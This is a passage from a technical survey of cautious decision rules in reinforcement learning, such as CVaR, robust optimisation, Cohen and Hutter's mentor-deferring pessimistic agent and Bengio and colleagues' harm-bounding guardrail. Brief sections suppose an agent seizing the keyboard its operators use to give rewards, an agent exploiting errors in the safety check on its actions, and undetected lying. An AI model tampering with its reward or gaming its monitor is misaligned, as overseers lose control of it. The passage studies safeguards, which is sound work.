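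Using the penalty alone leaves the rule with no estimate of quality for pessimism to lower, so it picks the answer most like the base policy's usual answers to school mathematics problems. This works to the extent that familiar-looking answers are more often correct. Similarly, the simulated hopper stayed upright with meaningless rewards because its data contained only upright behaviour. A larger penalty can reduce the influence of a bad reward model, but it provides no information about which unfamiliar answers are good.

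## Whether cautious rules prevent catastrophes

An overrated answer from a language model to a school mathematics problem does little harm, because someone can check it and ask again, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. How well a cautious rule guards against a catastrophe depends on whether its probability is known, it is known only to be possible, or the system's models all leave it out.

### A disaster with a known probability

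Suppose an action usually pays v, but with a small probability p a disaster lowers the payoff by L. As long as p is no larger than α, the action's CVaR (the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes) is

v − (p/α) · L

If an action yields v but has probability p of a disaster that loses L, its expected value is v − pL. CVaR averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes, which multiplies the weight of the disaster by 1/α. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.0001, the disaster lowers the score by only 0.002L. A loss of 1,000 therefore lowers it by 2, and an agent maximizing CVaR would accept the risk for an extra reward of 3. The loss counts in full only if α is as low as p. A method that learns from only the worst fraction α of episodes would then need about 10,000 episodes for each one it kept.

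Entropic risk, by contrast, gives a disaster a weight that grows exponentially with the size of the loss. For a large loss L with probability p, it subtracts roughly L − θ · ln(1/p). The table shows how much each rule subtracts for a loss of 1,000.

| Probability of disaster | Expected value | CVaR at 5% | Entropic risk, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 200 | 954 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 908 |
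| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 862 |

Entropic risk at this setting rejects almost any action with a conceivable disaster, however unlikely.

The period over which a designer applies CVaR matters as much as α. Suppose an action usually yields 3 more than a safe alternative, but each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 and ending the deployment. The CVaR of a single use at 5% is about 1 above the safe alternative's. But the chance that the disaster has happened passes 5% after 513 uses. In the worst 5% of long deployments, the disaster comes after about 250 uses on average, and the total is about 240 below the safe alternative's. A designer who wants to prevent a single ruinous event therefore has to apply CVaR to the whole deployment.

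### A disaster too rare to have happened yet

Often nobody knows p, and the records contain no disaster. If each trial has an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this equal to 0.05, which gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a disaster has a probability below one in a million per trial, a developer needs about three million trials without one, by what statisticians call the rule of three. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each complete ten trials a day would take 300 days. A single disaster would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. The trials also have to use the same policy in the same conditions, so the developer has to restart the count after a substantial update to the policy.

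A worst-case rule can use this bound. After 10,000 trials without a disaster, p could be as high as 0.0003, so a disaster with a loss of one million lowers the worst-case expected payoff by 300. But someone has to specify that such a disaster is possible and how large the loss would be. A CVaR estimate based only on those 10,000 records would include no penalty for the disaster.

Engineers can estimate the probability p of a disaster without waiting for one if they know what would have to go wrong. Suppose a disaster requires two independent faults, each with probability 0.001, so that p is one in a million. Plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to estimate p with a standard error of 10%. Importance sampling instead makes each fault occur in half the runs. Both faults then occur in a quarter of the runs, and each such run counts as (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004 of a disaster. The average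 is still one in a million, but about 300 runs give the same accuracy. CeSoR used the same kind of reweighting when it trained on difficult conditions.

The calculation assumes that the fault rates are correct and that the faults are independent. If one cause, such as a power cut, can produce both faults, the true probability could be as high as one in a thousand, and running more of these simulations would not reveal it.

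### What 1R2R's tests can show

Rigter and colleagues designed 1R2R to guard against both chance and model uncertainty. It trains seven networks to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the best five. At each simulated step, it draws ten possible next states from these networks, ranks them by estimated value, and continues from one of the worst 50% to 90%, depending on the CVaR level. Because this selection happens at every step, five steps at the 50% level can make a run of bad outcomes up to 32 times as likely. Half of the policy's training data come from these simulations and half from recorded data.

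A disastrous next state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears among the ten draws about once in 1,000 steps. CVaR at 50% then doubles its chance of being selected, so the disaster happens in the simulation 2 times in 10,000, which is again p/α.

The networks may also fail to represent a rare disaster that the records do contain. Each one predicts a normal distribution, which Rigter and colleagues say makes their implementation unsuitable when the next state can fall into separate clusters. The earlier gamble, for example, pays 10 with probability 0.999 and otherwise loses 2,990. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a standard deviation of about 95, so the loss is more than 31 standard deviations below the mean. In practice, draws from that distribution would never include the loss.

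1R2R did reduce bad outcomes that occur more often. In the currency task, the agent must exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline, and waiting for a better rate is risky. In the HIV task, it chooses doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies randomly. The table compares the CVaR version of 1R2R with the same algorithm without risk aversion, CODAC (an earlier risk-averse method) and RAMBO (a pessimistic method that aims for the best average).

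| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

Risk aversion clearly helped in the currency task. In the HIV task, RAMBO did about as well without any special concern for bad luck.

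Rigter and colleagues also tested walking robots in simulated gusts of wind. On three of the four medium-replay datasets, which hold everything a policy tried while learning, 1R2R had the best result over the worst 10% of episodes. But on the walker's medium-expert data with strong wind, it scored 10.8, while TD3+BC, a method that stays close to the recorded actions and doesn't account for risk, scored 60.2.

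For these robots, the researchers ran 20 episodes at a time and averaged the worst two. They repeated this ten times for each of five training runs, for a total of 1,000 episodes per dataset. By the rule of three, even 1,000 episodes without a disaster could not rule out a 0.3% chance of one per episode. The newer experiments have the same limit, because they provide evidence about bad outcomes that turn up in ordinary training batches. Mead and colleagues targeted the worst 5% of episodes in 2025, and Luo and Delage tested noisy regions of mazes and landing sites in 2026.

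### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

If every model a system uses omits a disaster, the system's calculations include neither the disaster's probability nor its severity. A system that learns by trial and error would discover the omission only by causing the disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, and recommends giving high-stakes systems a supervisor to consult.

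*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with such a supervisor, called a mentor. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, which may include all computable ones. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history. The agent assigns every model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

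A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the worst of these models. That reward is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how much the mentor would earn.
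4. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's figure exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of consulting the mentor approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

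1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c depends on the event and is smaller for more complicated ones.

The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and from then on predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the second model stays exactly c times as probable as the true model. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, so with β close enough to 1, the second model probably stays in the agent's set permanently. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers to the mentor.

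E will probably never happen if the mentor would never cause it and the designers have an upper limit on how much computation it would take to detect E from the history. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens.

### The price of respecting precedent

The same argument applies to every new event of limited complexity, whether good or bad. With β high enough, an agent that had never seen an epidemic or a disease being cured would be as reluctant to cause one as the other. The agent can still outperform its mentor without causing new kinds of events. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

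The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1% and the twin for some event is a thousandth as probable. To limit the chance of causing the event to 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. At β = 0.99 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision would help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. If that probability reached 90%, β could be about 0.99999.

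Several assumptions limit the theorem further. The true environment must be among the agent's models, which is easier to accept for the set of all computable models than for any set a real computer could search. For the results about reward, the mentor's policy must also be among the agent's models of the mentor, and the true rewards must always be above some positive number. The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to E next year counts as a separate event, which may be much harder to compute and so may need a higher β.

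In a forum post announcing the paper and sharing its title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen doubts how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety, and he accepts that it might never do much better than a human (michaelcohen, 2020). He also says the agent is definitely not tractable, and worries that practical approximations could lose the safety results.

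The paper takes a more hopeful view, suggesting that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit any pattern that its observations made 99% likely to be real, and that people overlook many such patterns. That may be true, but 99% is far below the level the safety theorem required in the example above.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter* in a comment on michaelcohen's post, thinks people underrate the point that avoiding drastic actions in new situations would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. But he doubts that a method with no knowledge of what people value can be safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and still useful enough to replace other techniques. He also writes that the agent consults its mentor finitely many times. The theorem shows only that the probability of consulting the mentor approaches zero, which can happen slowly enough that the consultations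 never stop.

### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar set of models to check another system's actions. Each model predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if a cautious estimate of that probability is too high. If one of the models is right, the highest prediction is an upper bound on the true probability, even if nobody knows which model is right.

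To exclude very implausible theories, the guardrail ranks all theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction s of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is 0.77%, so a guardrail that used the average and blocked actions above 1% would allow this one. With s = 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps the first two theories, estimates 2%, and blocks the action. With s = 0.01 or less, it keeps all three, estimates 50%, and also blocks the action.

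If s is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true chance of harm for any action. This holds even when the data are not independent, as when an agent's own actions affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm (theory 3 in the table) gives an upper bound on the true chance of harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

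The researchers tested the guardrails on a game with ten slot machines, each described by ten yes-or-no features. One of 1,024 possible hidden patterns determines which features add to a machine's average payout. A payout above a certain threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game, so seeking high payouts conflicts with the agent's safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds for each setting.

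With s close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With s close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average chance of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Since all 1,024 patterns started with equal probability, a guarantee with δ at 5% needs s below about 0.00005, which makes the guardrail extremely cautious.

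A high rate of overestimation did not reliably indicate safety either. At large values of s, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theory guaranteed, but mainly for fairly safe actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because 25 actions that each have a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

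Real systems would have to use neural networks to approximate the probability of each theory. Bengio and colleagues ask what would stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate used to check its actions. This would be another case of predictor exploitation, with the safety check as the predictor.

### If the reward does not count the catastrophe

CVaR and worst-case rules guard against low rewards, so they do not guard against a catastrophe that does not lower the reward. Multiplying the catastrophe's weight by 20 makes no difference if its recorded loss is zero.

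Cohen and Hutter's agent is less exposed to this problem, since it always considers models in which a new event ends all reward. Their informal example is an agent whose operators type its reward on a keyboard. In one model, the reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and in another, it depends only on which keys are pressed. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that includes both models expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would be unhappy and the first model would then predict low reward. Cohen and Hutter warn that this is only a plausible argument, and that the worry about the ordinary agent deserves more weight than the reassurance about the pessimistic one.

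*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later forum post, extends the idea to lying. If lies are always punished in the training data, a model in which every lie earns the minimum reward, even a lie no human would notice, fits the data well. An agent trained against the worst well-fitting model would then avoid lying. The argument depends on clean data, because this model would fit less well if an undetected lie had earned a high reward in training. Similarly, the twin model protects only against unprecedented events. If a factory has already polluted a river and its reward stayed high, the theorem gives no protection against another discharge of the same kind.

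Bengio and colleagues separate harm from reward altogether, but their method needs data that contain information about harm, and they leave collecting such data to future work. They also consider the possibility that the record of harm is faulty. As long as the recording works, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well, so a cautious enough guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the record is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

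### If no option is safe

All these designs need something safe to fall back on. Cohen and Hutter's agent has its mentor, and in the slot-machine game, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action. A car on a motorway has no such fallback. Suppose its sensors report a fault. There is a 59% chance that the alarm is false and every action is harmless, with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, exactly one of three models is correct, and a different action is disastrous under each.

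| Option | Disastrous if | Probability | Payoff then | Expected value | CVaR at 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | the brakes are failing | 30% | −990 | −297 | −990 | −990 |
| Stop in the lane | a lorry is close behind | 10% | −1,000 | −100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Pull over | the hard shoulder is blocked | 1% | −1,000 | −10 | −200 | −1,000 |

Expected value and CVaR both favor pulling over. The worst-case rule favors driving on, because −990 is slightly better than −1,000, even though driving on is thirty times as likely to end in disaster. If all three disasters were equally bad, the worst-case rule would rank the options equally.

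More pessimism can therefore make the choice worse. With β = 0.95, an agent that adds models in order of probability pulls over, because it stops adding them before it reaches the one in which the shoulder is blocked. With β = 0.999, it includes all four models and keeps driving.

Rewards in Cohen and Hutter's design cannot fall below 0, so three disasters that each ended all reward would score the same, and the agent would hand control to its mentor. Handing over control helps only if the mentor can respond in time and knows what to do. Their theorem explicitly allows for the mentor to cause the disaster.

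*Safety cases for Pessimism* accepts that an agent can't act if every action has a plausible bad ending. It suggests adding training data that show some actions to be harmless, or making disastrous models more complicated and so less plausible, or being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. The post calls it "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one" if pessimism still hampers the agent too much. This is reasonable for a system that answers questions, since it can decline to answer. But a car in fast traffic, or a surgical robot halfway through an operation, can fail catastrophically by doing nothing.

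## What caution costs and how its degree is set

Even when no disaster would have happened, a cautious rule can lower the average payoff, leave good actions untried, and need more data and computation. In the three-action example, choosing B instead of C lowers the expected value by 2 points, and choosing A lowers it by 4. In return, B raises the expected payoff under the worst model from −6 to 7, and A also removes the 5% chance of losing 50.

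Those figures assume that C's four models are equally likely. If the fourth model had a probability of only 1%, C would be worth 13.8, and choosing B would give up 6.8. If its probability were 40%, C would be worth 6, and choosing B would gain 1. We can apply a worst-case rule without these probabilities, but we need them to calculate how much the rule gives up.

Never trying C loses more per choice when the choice recurs. Suppose the system chooses 100 times and C pays the same amount every time. Trying C once, and switching to B if C pays −6, earns 1,222 on average, while always choosing B earns 700. Always choosing B therefore loses about 5.2 per choice, compared with 2 when the system chooses only once.

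### The price of robustness

*The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, gave the payoff lost to caution its usual name. Soyster's original form of robust optimisation prepares for every uncertain quantity to take its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim's method lets the designer set a budget Γ and finds the best plan that works whichever Γ of the quantities take their worst values. If the original problem is a linear programme, so is the robust one.

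Suppose a constraint contains n uncertain quantities that vary independently and symmetrically within known ranges. The chance that the plan violates the constraint is then at most

exp(−Γ²/(2n))

To keep this below 1%, Γ has to be about 3√n, which is 9.6 out of 10 quantities, 43 out of 200 or 303 out of 10,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so a plan with many uncertain quantities needs to allow for only a small share of them going wrong.

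Bertsimas and Sim's example is a cargo chosen from 200 items, with a weight limit of 4,000. Each item has an estimated weight between 20 and 29, which may be wrong by up to 10%. The best cargo is worth 5,592 if the estimates are exact. Allowing for every item to be as heavy as possible lowers this by 5.5%, to 5,283. With a budget of 36.8 items, the best cargo is worth 5,506, a loss of 1.5%, which is little more than a quarter of the loss under full protection. This budget still gives nearly all the protection, since a sharper version of the bound limits the chance of overloading to 0.57%.

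This advantage disappears if the errors have a common cause. Suppose faulty scales made every weight wrong by the same percentage, equally likely to be anything from −10% to 10%. The cargo chosen with a budget of 36.8 would be too heavy more than a third of the time.

### Seeing the whole trade-off

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, let the designer see the price before choosing a policy. They score each policy by

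λ · (return under the best-guess model) + (1 − λ) · (return under the worst model)

When only the rewards are uncertain, their method finds the best policies for every λ from 0 to 1 in a single procedure. In the three-action example, choosing by a score of this kind gives C if λ is above 0.87 and B otherwise.

In one application of the method, a machine becomes more expensive to run as it wears, until its owner replaces it. The running costs are uncertain. The policy that is best for the estimated costs costs a total of 16.79 if the estimates are right and 29.28 in the worst case. The most robust policy costs 18.76 if the estimates are right and 25.68 in the worst case. Full robustness therefore raises the estimated cost by about 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%. The owner can also choose a policy in between.

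Uncertain transition probabilities make the compromise harder to compute, because the best action can depend on how the system reached its current state. Suppose a state offers a certain 5 or a gamble worth 8 under the best-guess model and 4 under the worst, and the two models are weighted equally. If the system arrived by a route that exists in both models, the gamble is better, because its payoffs across the two models add up to 12, compared with 10 for the certain option. If the route exists only in the worst model, only that model's payoffs count, and the certain 5 is better than the gamble's 4. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot make both choices.

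### Data and computation

A robust system still has to estimate the model at the centre of its set. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data this takes when a simulator can provide samples for any state and action. With S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, ordinary learning needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples to come within ε of the best policy. If the opponent may move up to a fraction σ of the probability at each step, a limit on total variation, robust learning needs

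SA / ((1 − γ)² ε²) · min( 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ )

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this number is never larger than the ordinary one, and with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it is a tenth as large.

The opponent can send 10% of the probability to the worst state at every step, so no state can stay much better than the others for long. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best and worst states therefore differ in value by at most about 9, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. The robust problem needs fewer samples because values in a smaller range take fewer samples to estimate.

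Chi-squared sets can have the opposite effect. At σ = 1, robust learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times as many when γ = 0.99. One likely reason is that the opponent can make rare events much more likely, here raising a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01, so the system has to estimate very small probabilities accurately.

Linking the actions within a state, as s-rectangular sets do, may also increase the amount of data needed. With ten actions, Yang and colleagues' upper bounds on this amount are 10 times higher for s-rectangular sets than for (s, a)-rectangular sets when the sets limit the sum of the changes, and 100 times higher when they are chi-squared sets. With s-rectangular sets, the best policy may be randomised, so the proof has to cover every randomised policy. Upper bounds can overstate how much data a system needs.

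Even where robust learning needs less data, the resulting policy may have a lower average return. The sample counts measure how much data it takes to get close to the best robust policy, and that policy may not have the highest average return.

Robust planning can be almost as fast as ordinary planning, but training large ensembles takes a lot of computation and memory. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) estimates that EDAC, which penalises disagreement among many Q-functions, needs 2,500 megabytes of graphics memory, ten times as much as a method with a few small value functions.

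### Why permanent pessimism stops learning

A system that always takes the action with the highest lower confidence bound collects no data on the other actions, so it never learns whether an untried action is better.

Removing all the safeguards at once can also fail. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots offline with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then let them continue learning by trial and error. When they stopped using the offline data, success rates often collapsed early in the new training. The main exception was a door-opening task where the success rate was already low. But keeping CQL's penalty did not clearly improve final performance on any of the four tasks, and sometimes reduced it.

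Cho and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the early collapse, including updating the value function more often and collecting data with the old policy for a period. None worked reliably. Penalising changes to the value function slowed those changes, but success rates still collapsed.

Their algorithm, ANCHOR, restrains the policy instead. It maximises

average estimated value − β · KL(π, π_off)

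where π_off is the policy learned offline. The weight β falls steadily to zero, and a small part of CQL's penalty stays in place throughout. On six robot tasks, with 400,000 steps of online training each, Cho and colleagues report smaller early drops and the best average final success rate among the methods they compared.

Anchoring to the offline policy also loses reward, and the loss grows with the length of the anchored phase and with the gap between the offline policy and the best one. The better the offline policy, the longer a designer can keep the anchor.

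Pessimism can also persist in the value function after the designer removes the penalty. The method in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the offline policy but starts the online phase with a new value function. In its experiments, the estimates from a reused value function stayed low throughout online training, while those from a new one rose quickly and were more accurate.

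How much caution is useful depends on whether the task changes. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies that avoided uncertain predictions did best when the task stayed the same, while policies trained mainly for high predicted returns adapted better to changes in gravity, friction, noise and rewards. The paper's algorithm, HiP3, trains a range of policies offline and learns online which one to use in each state.

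The table compares HiP3 with two other methods. Cal-QL is a version of CQL designed for later online training, and MBPO learns a world model and a policy from scratch. The scores are averages over three simulated robots after 100,000 steps of online training.

| Task and offline data | Cal-QL | MBPO (no offline data) | HiP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, random data | 9.9 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| Same task, medium-expert data | 104.8 | 71.9 | 92.9 |
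| Changed task, random data | 7.4 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| Changed task, medium-expert data | 77.2 | 59.4 | 82.8 |

Cal-QL did best when the records were good and the task stayed the same. With random records, it did far worse than MBPO, which starts from scratch, although part of that gap probably comes from MBPO's world model, which helps it learn from few trials. Over all 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the unchanged tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones, while Cal-QL averaged 65.7 and 44.3. HiP3's performance still drops early on, and the trial runs it uses to choose its candidate policies don't count towards the 100,000 steps. Training HiP3 took 15.6 hours, compared with 14.2 for a version with a single policy.

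*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that no single method of this kind is best in every environment. It treats the choice of method as another setting, and uses online trials to find the candidate policies that will perform best after further training.

If even a few trials are too dangerous, the system can ask an expert instead. In Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, the expert judges which of two actions is better, and the system asks only about actions similar to recorded ones. The penalty is weak where the policy's actions resemble recorded ones and stronger elsewhere. The expert in these experiments was the value function of a stronger policy trained partly online, so the results don't show how well human answers would work.

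### Choosing α

The penalty weight and the radius of an ambiguity set usually allow for errors in the estimates, so data can help to set them. When the level α in CVaR expresses how much someone minds bad results, that person has to choose it. For example, data cannot determine whether a patient should care about the worst 5% of outcomes or the worst 20%.

A trade-off curve helps because it shows how much performance would be lost at each level of caution. The amount of data still limits how small α can usefully be, since the average uses only the worst fraction α of episodes.

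### Setting the penalty and the radius

Concentration bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, turn a chosen failure probability into a margin or a radius. The designer can also use several failure probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets, each with its own confidence level.

These bounds describe the process that produced the records, which may differ from the conditions in which the system is used. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of a treatment, with payoffs between 0 and 1, which gives a 95% margin of 0.012. If the treatment is worth 0.05 less for next year's patients, a lower bound based on a correct average for past patients will be about 0.04 too high. More records of past patients would shrink the margin and slightly increase the error.

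Cross-validation avoids much of the excess caution in theoretical bounds. The designer tries several levels of caution on part of the records and keeps the one that does best on the rest. This suits a shop deciding how much stock to order, because the shop can calculate from each day's recorded demand what any order would have earned.

Plans with many steps are harder to test this way because the records show only the results of actions that somebody took. If the recorded policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million would follow a particular plan from start to finish. The designer then has to rely on another predictor to estimate the reward the plan would have produced.

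Cross-validation also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, because the winning setting's score tends to be too high. If a possible disaster is missing from the records, cross-validation favours settings with too little caution, because it counts the performance lost to caution but none of the harm that caution prevents.

A trend across a few settings is also weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a curve to the results from three penalty strengths to find the best one, but if penalty strength had no effect, three results would still rise with it one time in six by chance.

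Conformal calibration also uses held-out records, but it uses them to measure the size of the predictor's errors. With 99 held-out cases, the error on a new case has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. This is true for any distribution of errors, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones.

Upadhyay's algorithm, UNIQ, uses this idea in offline reinforcement learning. For each held-out record, it measures the gap between the estimated value of the state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then uses a high quantile of these gaps as the unit for measuring how much several value functions disagree, and trains more cautiously in states where they disagree by more than one unit.

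This makes disagreement comparable between tasks, but Upadhyay notes that it gives no per-state guarantee and that the coverage holds only at the time of calibration. The gaps can also miss errors that all the values share. If γ is 0.99 and every value is 100 too high, each gap changes by at most 1.

UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from its value estimates, and calibration did not remove the need to choose κ.

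| Dataset | κ = 0 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 82.5 | 77.4 |
| Hopper, mixed | 58.1 | 13.7 |

Upadhyay concludes that no single κ is best for every task. But κ = 0 did better on both of these tasks, and choosing κ separately for each of four tasks raised the average only from 57.7 to 59.4.

These figures come from one training run per setting and are hard to reconcile with UNIQ's main results. On the hopper's mixed data, the full method scored 59.3 in this run, but its average in the main results was 101.6 over three runs, including this one. The other two runs would have had to average about 123, far above any other method's score on that dataset.

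Many designers set the radius of the uncertainty set by judgement, and Shi and colleagues describe the usual set as "hand-picked". Using judgement lets designers allow for changes that don't yet appear in any record, such as a new supplier or a colder winter. But nobody can check the chosen radius until the change happens, and a designer who dislikes the resulting policy can always shrink the set.

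### When the policy exploits the calibrated penalty

Testing a penalty on held-out records measures how well it works for actions that earlier policies took. The new policy, however, searches for actions with high penalised scores, so it tends to select an action whose lower bound has failed, even if 90% of the bounds hold.

A margin that covers every action at once prevents this if conditions stay the same. An ordinary conformal margin or a radius chosen by cross-validation doesn't provide that protection. A radius chosen by judgement provides it only if the uncertainty set happens to be large enough.

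A partial remedy is to test the penalty on the actions that the new policy chooses. The designer can run the policy on a small scale, compare its predicted and actual payoffs, and increase the penalty if the predictions are too high. The retrained policy may choose different actions, so the designer has to repeat the test. This approach is practical only if mistakes during the trials are tolerable, and it can easily miss a rare disaster.

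### When caution costs nothing

Caution does not lower the average payoff when it chooses the less risky of two actions with the same average. It can raise the average when the original estimates are so poor that the penalty corrects more bad choices than it causes. This happened with CQL's penalty on the robot datasets and with penalties for best-of-N sampling with a weak reward model.

Robustness can also help when a planner has to simplify its model. If a problem has too many states, the planner can merge similar ones into groups, but the value of a group then depends on which of its states the system is in. Petrik and Subramanian (2014), in *RAAM*, plan for the worst mix of states within each group. Compared with classical methods, this reduces the bound on the policy's loss by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The actual loss may shrink much less,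 since the bound describes the hardest problems.
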